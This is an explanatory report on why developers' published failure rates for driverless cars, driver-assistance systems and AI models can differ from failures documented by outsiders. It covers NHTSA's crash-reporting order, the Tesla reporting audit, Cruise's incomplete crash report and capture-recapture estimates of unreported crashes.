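# Reconciling AI developers' safety statistics with failures found by outsiders

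## Why a developer's figures and outside evidence disagree

Companies that make driverless cars, driver-assistance software and AI models publish figures on how rarely their products fail. Regulators, researchers, journalists and users document failures, sometimes on video, that seem to contradict those figures. Often the figures and the reports of failures are both accurate.

Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, and people use it 500 million times a month. Its developer should then expect about 500 failures a month. If outsiders collect and verify 100 of that month's failures, the developer's rate and the outsiders' reports are both correct, and the outsiders have found only about a fifth of the expected failures.

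The developer's figure is a safety claim: a public statement of how often a system fails, usually a rate or a comparison with people. The 100 reports are field evidence, meaning records of how the system behaved in real use, as opposed to tests before release. Anyone who wants to set one against the other needs an event definition, which is the rule that decides which failures count ("an airbag deployed", say), and the exposure, which is the amount of use over which the counting runs, in miles, trips, users or conversations. Then

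$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{events}}{\text{exposure}}$$

A baseline is the rate that a system's rate is compared with, such as the crash rate of human drivers in the same city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the human baseline as 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

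Crash rates for cars also depend on who is driving. *Levels of Automation*, published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises the scale set by the engineering society SAE. At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver stays fully responsible. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver. A Level 2 crash rate therefore measures the driver and the system together, and a good rate may be due in large part to the driver.

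### Six sources of disagreement

Real disputes are more complicated than the invented one because the two sides rarely use the same definitions or records. A developer's figure and outsiders' reports can disagree for six reasons, and several can apply at once.

Developers and outsiders may be counting different events. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) applies several definitions of a serious crash to 2,450 US crashes from company reports on automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task in at least some conditions. Counting only crashes with an airbag deployment or at least a minor injury left 319, or 13%. Adding every crash after which any vehicle was towed raised the total to 1,052, or 43%. Damage explains little of that increase. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's was towed in 159, which Jang attributes to fleet operators recovering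 any car that cannot resume driving itself. Federal crash reports also include very minor collisions, and Waymo says 43% of those it reported involved a change in speed of less than 1 mph. A company quoting the 319 and a critic quoting the 2,450 could therefore be describing the same set of crashes. Applying both counting rules to one list of individual crashes would show whether they account for the disagreement.

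Exposure can differ in type as well as amount. Crashes are much rarer per mile on highways than on city streets, so a system that people use mainly on highways will show a low crash rate whether or not it drives well. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* re-examined one manufacturer's claim that cars in its more automated mode crashed 43% less often than cars in a less automated one. Adjusting for road type reduced the advantage to 10%. This kind of adjustment requires a breakdown of miles by road type, but no new crash reports. If the advantage shrinks when crash rates are compared on the same type of road, the mix of roads produced part of the original difference.

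A developer can report its own system's rate correctly but compare it with the wrong baseline. Reuters (2026) pointed out that Tesla compares its cars, which average 4.1 years old, with a national fleet that averages 12.8 years, although nearly all carmakers have added crash-avoidance features since those older cars were built. To test the baseline, an analyst can keep the developer's rate and compare it with the rate for cars of similar age, on similar roads, in the same places. Any change in the claimed advantage then comes from the baseline.

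Some failures meet everyone's definition but are missing from the developer's records. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes how this happened with Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. Tesla learned of crashes over a data link that required a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and it mostly received data only when a crash set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA's investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla had not been notified of over the link. Finding such gaps requires comparing the developer's list, crash by crash, with a second list drawn from police files, complaints or lawsuits. A crash absent from the developer's list is a missing record only if it meets the developer's own definition; otherwise, the disagreement is about what counts as an event, which better record-keeping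 won't resolve.

A developer's figures and outside evidence can also disagree because the software changes during the period the figures cover. Suppose a system fails once per million uses for eleven months, and an update in December raises this to ten per million. With equal use each month, the annual figure is 1.75 per million, which is accurate for the year but far too low for December. An update can also have mixed effects. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that each update to Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's newer driver-assistance software, improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Separating the effect of updates from the other explanations requires the software version for every failure and every mile driven. Outsiders often can't get the version even for the failures, because it is one of three items in a crash report that a company may ask to keep confidential,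 according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

Finally, a developer may say something false. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company gave the agency a video showing it on the same day, but did not correct the report or include the dragging in a later one. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility and would pay a $500,000 fine. The report concerned a single crash rather than a statistic, but the case shows what proof an accusation of dishonesty needs. To an outsider, a false statement can look exactly like a missing record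 unless there is evidence of what the company knew when it made the statement, in its own video, logs and messages. Outsiders seldom have that evidence without an investigator's powers, so a discrepancy in the numbers is weak grounds for alleging dishonesty.

### Evidence of a rate and evidence that a failure exists

Only developers see nearly all the use of their systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents involving their own AI agents (software that carries out tasks with tools its developer or user has connected), while public databases hold only what somebody reported publicly or volunteered. The developer therefore usually has the only good count of how much its system is used. It also decides what counts as an event and what baseline to compare against, and it has a stake in the result.

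*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a tension to manage, not a reason to discard developers' studies, since a technically meaningful evaluation often needs the operator's data. It calls for open definitions and methods, and for independent replication where feasible. That seems right, but replication depends on data the holder may not want to release. In January 2017 NHTSA itself published the claim that the rate of Tesla crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, a steering feature. Quality Control Systems Corporation had to go to court to get the data, and its report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), found the conclusion "not well-founded".

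Outsiders have the opposite problem, because they work from cases that happened to come to light. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies told investors, warns that incident databases rely on media coverage. They miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking developers. Publicity can also raise the number of reports when the product hasn't changed. Medicine has long had the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* lists publicity among the influences on whether people report side effects, and cautions that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events".

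A list of cases can establish that a failure exists and what it looks like, which is sometimes all a regulator needs. In the Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that the system was in use. It set aside 377 because the evidence was indeterminate, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash. Of the remainder, 211 followed one pattern: the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that this was a safety defect, though it said gaps in Tesla's data left the actual crash rate uncertain.

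People who prefer rates worry that reasoning from cases invites overreaction. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that these technologies should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". That is hard to dispute if the question is whether a system causes more crashes than people do, but that isn't the only question. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who studies autonomous vehicles, replies in effect that safety involves more than net crash rates. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) observes that a vehicle with an acceptable overall rate can still be subject to recall over one specific dangerous behaviour.

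The invented system shows how the developer's figure and the outside evidence can both be right. Suppose that 400 of its 500 monthly failures happen in one setting, which accounts for one use in 10,000. The system is used there 50,000 times a month, so it fails once in every 125 uses. The developer's overall rate of one failure in a million uses is still correct, but anyone who tries that setting a few hundred times will probably run into the failure.

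A low failure rate and a list of failures can both be accurate, because any rate above zero allows for some failures and averages over the places where they cluster. The developer's rate implied 500 failures, so the 100 reported cases don't refute it. They don't confirm it either, because the list doesn't show what share of failures outsiders hear about. If they hear of one in five, 100 reports fit the claim. If they hear of one in fifty, there were 5,000 failures, and the true rate is one in 100,000, ten times worse than the developer said.

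If the number of uses is known, a list of verified failures sets a minimum failure rate. A hundred verified failures in 500 million uses means a rate of at least one in five million. A developer's claimed rate becomes doubtful when this minimum is clearly above it. Suppose the claimed rate implies 500 failures a month. If failures happen independently, chance would usually move the monthly total by no more than about 45 in either direction, so 600 distinct, verified failures under the developer's own definition would be very hard to reconcile with the claim. The real margin is wider because a software fault can affect many users at once. One verified case is enough to refute a claim that a system never fails in a particular way.

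For most driving systems, outsiders can't calculate even a minimum crash rate, because companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the reporting order as an early warning of safety defects that is not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparison of different companies' technologies.

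## What the US crash-reporting order requires

NHTSA first issued the Standing General Order, which it describes as an early warning, in June 2021. The insurers' research institute, IIHS (2026), calls it the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation, so many outside checks on a developer's crash figures begin with the reports filed under it. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026, and they must report a crash only if it meets several criteria.

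### One crash, followed through the order

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes hard on the evening of 3 March for no obvious reason. The driver behind swerves around it and knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist gets up with a sore wrist, and the bicycle has a bent wheel. The taxi touches nobody and drives on.

A crash can be reportable even if the company's car hit nothing. The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's car is involved if it makes contact, or if someone alleges that its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's impact.

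The automation must also have been engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. The 30-second window keeps a crash in the record when the system hands control back just before impact. It also includes crashes in which a person had already been driving for 20 seconds, which is why IIHS wants the form to show the level of automation in use immediately before impact.

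The company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source and in any form, including news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. If a bystander posts a video blaming the taxi for a crash and the company sees it on 6 March, the time limit for reporting starts that day.

The deadline then depends on the outcome of the crash. A report is due within five calendar days if anyone died or went to hospital for treatment, if an air bag deployed in any vehicle, or if any vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user", which covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For automated driving systems, but not Level 2 systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle was towed away. The other driver struck the cyclist, so the taxi company must report by 11 March.

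If that driver had scraped a parked car instead, with no tow and no injuries, the five-day rule wouldn't apply. Companies must also file a monthly report for automated driving systems, but not for Level 2 cars, by the 15th of the following month. It covers crashes in which the company expects property damage to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage count only if the company's car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object. The company therefore doesn't have to report a crash in which another car bumps its taxi from behind at a red light and causes $600 in damage.

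Suppose the company learns on 20 March that the cyclist later went to hospital. This changes the "highest severity alleged", one of nine items for which new information means the company must update a five-day report. The update is due by 15 April. Monthly reports need no updates. The company does not have to check on the cyclist's condition, because NHTSA requires no further steps to gather details after the first report is filed.

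NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without the day of the crash or the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. It also removes anything the company has claimed as confidential business information. The order allows such claims for only three fields: the name of the automation version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in), and the narrative. To withhold part of a narrative, a company must bracket the passages and send a justification. NHTSA keeps those passages out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the request.

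The exception covers only three fields, but one of them is the narrative, which carries much of the information. Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) told NHTSA that other fields often read "other (see narrative)", so redacting the narrative also removes the information those fields point to. The version field can be uninformative even when nothing is redacted. The 2023 order referred to hardware and software versions, but the current one refers to a name, which can be a trade name. If a company enters a trade name that it keeps through many updates, an outsider can't tell which update the car was running.

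Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the maximum daily penalty, 100 reports that were each 50 days late would reach the cap.

### What NHTSA dropped, and why

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required more crash reports, and required them sooner, than later versions. The *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) relaxed some deadlines, and the 2025 version removed whole classes of crash from the reporting requirement.

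| What happened | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | 1 day, update on day 10 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days |
| Vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved, even without a strike | 1 day if involved, even without a strike | 5 days, if struck |
| Air bag only | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, automated driving system | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
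| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 1 day, update on day 10 | 5 days | No report |
| Any other crash, automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if it passes the damage test |
| Nothing new that month | Report saying so | Report saying so | No report |

Under the 2023 order, every named company with a vehicle or system in a crash had to report it, even if another company already had. Now one report is enough unless the companies hold materially different information.

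NHTSA explained the changes in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. One-day reports forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often began several days later. Most companies contacted the agency directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. Within months of the first order, the carmakers' trade group, Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2021), had asked for a single five-day report. NHTSA also found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion about whether a crash was new. It wrote that "fender bender" reports were less likely to give it something to act on, and that it designed the new test to filter out many cases in which another vehicle had hit a stationary automated car.

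The case for less paperwork is convincing, but NHTSA doesn't mention in its explanation that changing which crashes count makes reports from before and after the change not directly comparable. A driverless fleet that performed identically before and after 16 June 2025 would have fewer reported crashes afterwards, and so would a Level 2 system, because a tow-away alone no longer makes a crash count. Jang's tally of serious crashes by automated driving systems more than tripled once it included tow-aways, so this criterion can matter a great deal. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore requires first applying the 2025 rules to the older reports, as far as their contents allow.

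NHTSA estimates the remaining work at 19,208 hours a year across all companies, down from 31,319. It expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, at about two hours each. At the agency's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour, that comes to roughly $2.4 million a year.

Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) considers the estimate far too low, because carmakers have to examine every crash they hear about to find the ones that qualify. It notes that carmakers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices of deaths, injuries and property damage a year from 2018 to 2022 under an older programme. The objection is fair, but an extra hour on each of these would bring the total to only about $4.7 million, or 30 cents for each new vehicle sold in the United States. Small firms could find the cost harder to bear. Texas Department of Transportation (2026) thought two hours a report might be reasonable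 for a large company but too low for one with few staff.

### What commenters wanted in 2026

Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information from the public, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB last approved collection of the crash reports in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) opened the renewal to public comment in March 2026 and drew 14 responses. Most supported three more years of reporting but disagreed about what companies should report.

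Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing nonprofit, objected that companies have to report only the crashes they have notice of. Its example was Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford received data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed those data links to send crash information. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted it a month later. Consumer Reports wants to require any company that is technically able to receive such data to identify and report crashes. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, not just from vehicles' data links. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that collects less crash data will still have fewer crashes to report under the present rule.

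IIHS complained that the published file is very hard to use for research. For a study of Level 4 cars, it discarded 25% of the unique records because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no crash. Of the remaining crashes, 78% were less severe than those people normally report to the police. Excluding both groups left only about one in six of the unique records. IIHS asked for one up-to-date record per crash, monthly mileage by location, and an end to the redaction of entire narratives. It also suggested aligning the reporting threshold with what human drivers report to police, which would substantially reduce the number of reports.

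State agencies worried about losing those minor crashes. Virginia cited a 2021 study by N. J. Goodall, which found that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind at five times the national average rate. Low-speed rear-end crashes could therefore be an early sign of cars that brake when they shouldn't. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) made a similar argument about low-severity crashes in general. AAMVA misread the damage test as stricter than it is. It thought a crash had to cause more than $1,000 in damage *and* that the automated car had to be either the only vehicle or the striking one. But the kind of crash it worried about, a low-damage crash in which someone else hits the automated car, indeed no longer has to be reported. Texas wanted priority for incidents in which a car obstructs emergency services, public transport or trains,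 which need not involve an impact.

IIHS and the states want different things from the same reports. A comparison with human drivers needs crashes of the kind that people report to police, while a search for defects can also use minor crashes, such as one that only scrapes a bumper. IIHS proposed serving both purposes with a shorter form for minor crashes and a label showing which rule required each report. NHTSA could adopt the label without asking companies for new information, since they already choose between a five-day and a monthly report when they file.

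The carmakers' alliance wanted to end Level 2 reporting. It argued that Level 2 steering and speed control was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, and that NHTSA would still have consumer complaints and the older claims programme. It also asked NHTSA to exclude minor damage, shorten the 30-second window to five seconds in line with European practice, and count the five-day deadline in business days. The alliance complained that crash counts are of limited use without vehicle numbers or mileage, but its recommended changes did not include collecting either.

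### Does NHTSA's answer hold up?

In May 2026 NHTSA kept the order as it was. It rejected the alliance's request to drop Level 2 reports, saying they had informed numerous investigations. It kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for drivers confused about who was in control. It also declined to collect mileage or near misses, or to require outside verification. Its general reasons were that the order serves as an early warning and that the additions would increase the burden on companies.

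This reasoning works for a single alarming crash, but much less well for patterns. If a car drags a pedestrian, an investigator doesn't need to know the fleet's mileage before starting an investigation. But suppose one company's reports of cars hitting parked vehicles rise from 10 a month to 20. The software may have got worse, or the fleet may have driven twice as far with the same crash rate. NHTSA can demand mileage once it starts an investigation, but mileage would help it decide whether to start one. The agency treats the request for mileage as a request for scorecards comparing companies, when the same figure is needed to compare one company's record from month to month.

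Elsewhere, NHTSA says that it uses the reports to understand "emerging crash trends" and that they may shed light on the overall safety of these systems. Both uses are limited without data on exposure, meaning how much the systems are driven. The agency's own staff appear to recognise these limits. Espeland (2026) described the crash data for NHTSA in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* and stated that "no safety claims are being made".

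The burden argument is weak for driverless fleets. Virginia limited its request to commercial operators, which already track their mileage, and noted that Waymo and Tesla publish mileage voluntarily. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report crashes of automated driving systems. If each filed a monthly mileage report and spent two hours on it, the time NHTSA allows for a crash report, the total would be 1,608 hours a year. That would add about 8% to the current burden, far less than the roughly 12,100 hours NHTSA has cut from its estimate. The agency has a better case for privately owned Level 2 cars, since Virginia itself accepted that manufacturers may see little of how customers use them.

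NHTSA has a stronger case for leaving out near misses. A driverless car brakes for other road users all day, and someone would have to decide which of those events were dangerous. Companies with different thresholds would produce counts that couldn't be compared, and a company with a sensitive detector would look worse than one with a poor detector. Minor crashes at least involve physical contact. But the $1,000 test depends on the damage a company reasonably expects, which gives companies some discretion that NHTSA otherwise tried to avoid. The test may exclude fewer crashes than the states fear, though. The carmakers' alliance says a small bump can easily cost more than $1,000 on a car covered in sensors.

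NHTSA argued against outside verification because it wants reports while evidence is fresh, and checking them first would cause delay. This is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but it doesn't apply to checking a sample six months later. NHTSA says it already compares reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and it has opened an audit of late reports by Tesla. State agencies can often get police records, but Virginia explained that a state can't reliably match them with company reports because the public file omits the exact date and location. It asked for unredacted copies under privacy restrictions. NHTSA answered that federal law forbids it to share confidential or personal information with third parties, including states, but promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more. If NHTSA is right about the law, the obstacle is either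 the law itself or the way NHTSA classifies the information.

### California, and the plan for a permanent rule

According to Virginia's comment, California already requires operators of automated driving systems to report both incidents and vehicle miles travelled to state regulators, whereas NHTSA declined to ask for mileage. California's reports are enough to calculate a crash rate if the incidents and the miles cover the same driving. But they can't supply the mileage missing from the federal data, which also cover Level 2 cars and every other state.

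Both NHTSA and the industry want to replace state requirements like California's. NHTSA wrote that a key principle of its policy on automated vehicles is to "supplant an onerous patchwork of State laws and regulations". The carmakers' alliance would support a national data repository that prohibited separate state and local reporting. If federal rules displaced California's while still leaving out mileage, regulators would know less than they do now. Virginia instead expects thinner federal reporting to lead more states to set up their own schemes in incompatible formats. A federal mileage requirement for driverless fleets would be better than either outcome, and would remove much of the reason for states to collect data separately.

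NHTSA could settle this in a planned regulation (RIN 2127-AM63) that would turn the order into a permanent rule. The current order, issued in April 2025, expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews or replaces it. The carmakers' alliance argues that a reporting system covering most new vehicles should go through formal rulemaking with public comment, and IIHS also wants public comment before any major change.

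NHTSA's planned crash-reporting rule is behind schedule. The law firm Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that the agency intended to publish a proposal that November. At the time, the order was still due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026, NHTSA was still "planning" the rule and discussing what would happen "if" it published one.

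Other work on driverless cars has moved faster. The Transportation Department's July 2026 agenda listed eight rulemakings to adapt vehicle safety standards to automated cars, according to the law firm Sidley (2026). NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish, before President Trump's term ends, new requirements for how such cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Those requirements would rely on tests of driving ability, and it would still take field evidence to show whether cars that pass the tests crash less on real roads.

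## Finding reports that are missing, late or incomplete

A crash can meet every reporting criterion in NHTSA's order and still be missing from the public file. The company may not hear of it, the news may not reach the department that files reports, or the company may decide that the order doesn't cover it. Other crashes are reported months late or without the most important details. Finding these problems takes a second source, because the published count doesn't show them.

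### Crashes the company never hears about

The data link from Tesla's cars mostly reports crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, so it misses many mild ones. NHTSA found that Tesla was also unaware of some severe crashes. A car that leaves a remote road at high speed, for example, can easily lose both the signal and the antenna that the link needs. The missing crashes are therefore not a random sample of all crashes.

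Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to file a claim after a crash. That difference may help explain why Tesla files so many reports. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), an investigation for the electric-car news site Electrek, puts Tesla's share of all Level 2 reports at about 85%, or nearly 4,000 crashes. NHTSA wrote in 2024 that Tesla's data link did not fully explain the gap between Tesla and the others. Lambert believes Tesla's systems also cover more miles than any rival's, but without mileage data, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the way the cars drive.

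### The audit of Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit (AQ25002) of Tesla's compliance with the reporting order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) identifies 123 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. The rules then in force required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others gradually. It attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

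Whether Tesla broke the rules depends on when it had notice of the crash, because the deadline runs from that date and not from the crash itself. If a faulty part stopped a car from sending anything, and nobody else told Tesla, the company had nothing to report. If an employee knew of the crash for months, the report was late. The answer is less clear if data reached Tesla's servers but nobody examined it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) restates the order's definition of notice, which covers information received in any form, including reports from vehicles. Under that definition, the deadline probably starts when the data arrives, though a company could argue that it hasn't received information until somebody can read it.

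Both versions of NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) begin with this issue. NHTSA asked Tesla for the date it first had notice of each of the 123 crashes. Where Tesla had given a report's source as "Internal Data Process Review", NHTSA asked what employees had done to discover the crash and when the first of them heard about it. It also asked how Tesla had identified reportable crashes since August 2021, and requested a dated list of failures in Tesla's database tools and in the flow of data from its cars.

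Tesla's explanation had mentioned one problem, but NHTSA's questions suggest there were several. NHTSA asked about communication modules in some cars that, according to preliminary information, may not have worked as designed. It excluded modules damaged in a crash, so it was asking about a different fault from the broken antennas. In the second version, dated 10 October, NHTSA added that some of Tesla's data sources had failed to flag crashes as intended, and that Tesla had begun going back through the older data. It asked whether Tesla had finished and which sources might still be incomplete. In a separate investigation into how FSD copes with glare and other poor visibility, NHTSA also reported that limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified uniformly. The agency believed this could have led to under-reporting.

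The most revealing difference between the two versions concerns crashes customers had reported to Tesla. In the first, dated 25 September, NHTSA said it had information about alleged crashes with Autopilot or FSD engaged, which Tesla had received as consumer claims but might not have reported. It told Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that had come in through its complaint, warranty or "toolbox" systems and that it had never reported to NHTSA. For each, Tesla was to give the software version, the mode in use, any injuries and any lawsuit. A complaint handled by a warranty department still gives the company notice, even if the staff who write crash reports never see it.

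The October version, which Tesla answered, drops that demand. Without giving a reason for the change, NHTSA instead asked Tesla to explain how it handles complaints and lawsuits, especially when its own data does not corroborate them. The answer could show whether Tesla interprets the order in a way that excludes many crashes. The order treats unverified allegations as notice of a crash, even if a driver says that FSD was on but the car sent no data. A company that waited for confirmation from the car would leave out the crashes in which the data link had failed. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered in September 2025 and which Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver. Still, a description of Tesla's procedures is less useful than a list of unreported crashes, which would have given a direct count of at least some of the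 missing reports.

Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret permanently. It argued that they would show competitors how its cars transmit data, how it finds and investigates incidents, and how it assesses its own data sources. It added that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. The response also contained full vehicle identification numbers, which should be withheld, but their presence is not a good reason to withhold the rest. An outsider would most need Tesla's assessment of its data sources to judge whether the fault is really fixed.

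In January 2026 Tesla asked for more time to answer questions about FSD, saying the audit was one of several investigations straining its staff, according to CBT News. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed the audit or penalised the company.

### Reports that omit what happened

Outsiders may know that a crash happened but be unable to learn how. By Lambert's count, Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports every year, along with the software version and whether the system was designed for that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives, so it is hard to believe that an account of a crash normally contains trade secrets. Tesla may redact less in its reports on driverless taxis. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* gives details from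 a September 2026 report, including that the car hit a pothole at about 29 mph with two riders aboard.

NHTSA can read the redacted passages and has used them in its work. For its Autopilot investigation, it examined 510 crashes from August 2022 to August 2023. It relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. Nobody outside the agency can repeat that analysis from the public file. Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a letter why it allows the redactions when its chief counsel can reject claims of confidentiality (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

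Lambert fills in details missing from Tesla's public crash reports by matching them to local news. The public file still gives the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that the city and vehicle match and that somebody died. This can identify a fatal crash, because a city has few of them in a month. It would work much less well for minor crashes, which are more common and seldom make the news. The method also starts from crashes that Tesla has reported, so it can't find missing reports.

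When Cruise met regulators about a crash in October 2023, it redacted nothing but left out the central fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A hit-and-run driver had knocked her into the car's path. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the meetings began. They played video of the crash but did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

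The department found out about the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. It concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, and that a bad internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. That doesn't explain why the written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

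The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in 2024, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September. The $500,000 fine in the federal criminal case, under a deferred prosecution agreement, brought the total to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits did more damage than the fines. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide within days of the suspension, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

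An audit that only checked whether Cruise had reported the crash would have found nothing wrong, because Cruise had reported it. Regulators discovered that the report was incomplete because one agency had evidence that another lacked and the two shared information. Checking whether reports are complete therefore requires comparing a sample of them with the video and logs.

### Estimating how many events nobody recorded

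Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) says that many companies have "drastically underreported" crashes, but gives no figure. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many crashes went unreported. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked. With crashes, two separate lists take the place of the two catches.

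Suppose a developer's list has 80 events, an outside list has 50, and 40 are on both. The developer recorded 40 of the 50 events that outsiders found, or 80%. If it recorded the same share of all events, its own 80 must be 80% of the total, $N$:

$$\frac{40}{50} = \frac{80}{N} \quad\text{so}\quad N = \frac{80 \times 50}{40} = 100$$

The developer's list has 80 events and the outsiders' list has 50, with 40 on both, so the estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. The two lists together contain 90 different events, which leaves about 10 on neither. If only 20 events were on both lists, the developer would have recorded 40% of what outsiders found. The estimated total would then be 80 × 50 / 20 = 200, with 110 events on the lists and 90 on neither. A smaller overlap also makes the estimate less precise. Chance could move the first estimate by about 10 in either direction, and the second by about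 60.

The calculation only works if both lists cover the same kind of event, in the same place and period. Suppose the 10 outside events missing from the developer's list turn out to be scrapes that don't meet the definition. Without them, the outside list has 40 events, the developer has all 40, and the estimate falls to 80, which means nothing is missing from the developer's list.

The analyst must also match the lists correctly. Missing 10 of the 40 true matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133, while false matches would lower it. NHTSA removes exact dates from the public file, so an outsider is likely to miss matches and overestimate the number of hidden crashes.

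The condition most likely to fail is that being on one list must not make an event more likely to be on the other. A severe crash fires the airbags, which alerts the developer, and it also attracts police and reporters. Suppose there are really 200 crashes, and both lists contain most of the severe ones but few of the minor ones:

| | Real total | Developer's list | Outside list | On both | Estimate |
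|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 45 | 40 | 36 | 50 |
| Minor | 150 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 150 |
| All together | 200 | 75 | 55 | 39 | 106 |

The combined estimate misses almost half of the crashes. Most of the crashes found in both sources are severe, so the developer appears to record 71% of all crashes when it records 37.5%. Estimating severe and minor crashes separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for minor crashes is based on only three matches. With two matches, that estimate would be 225, and with four it would be about 112.

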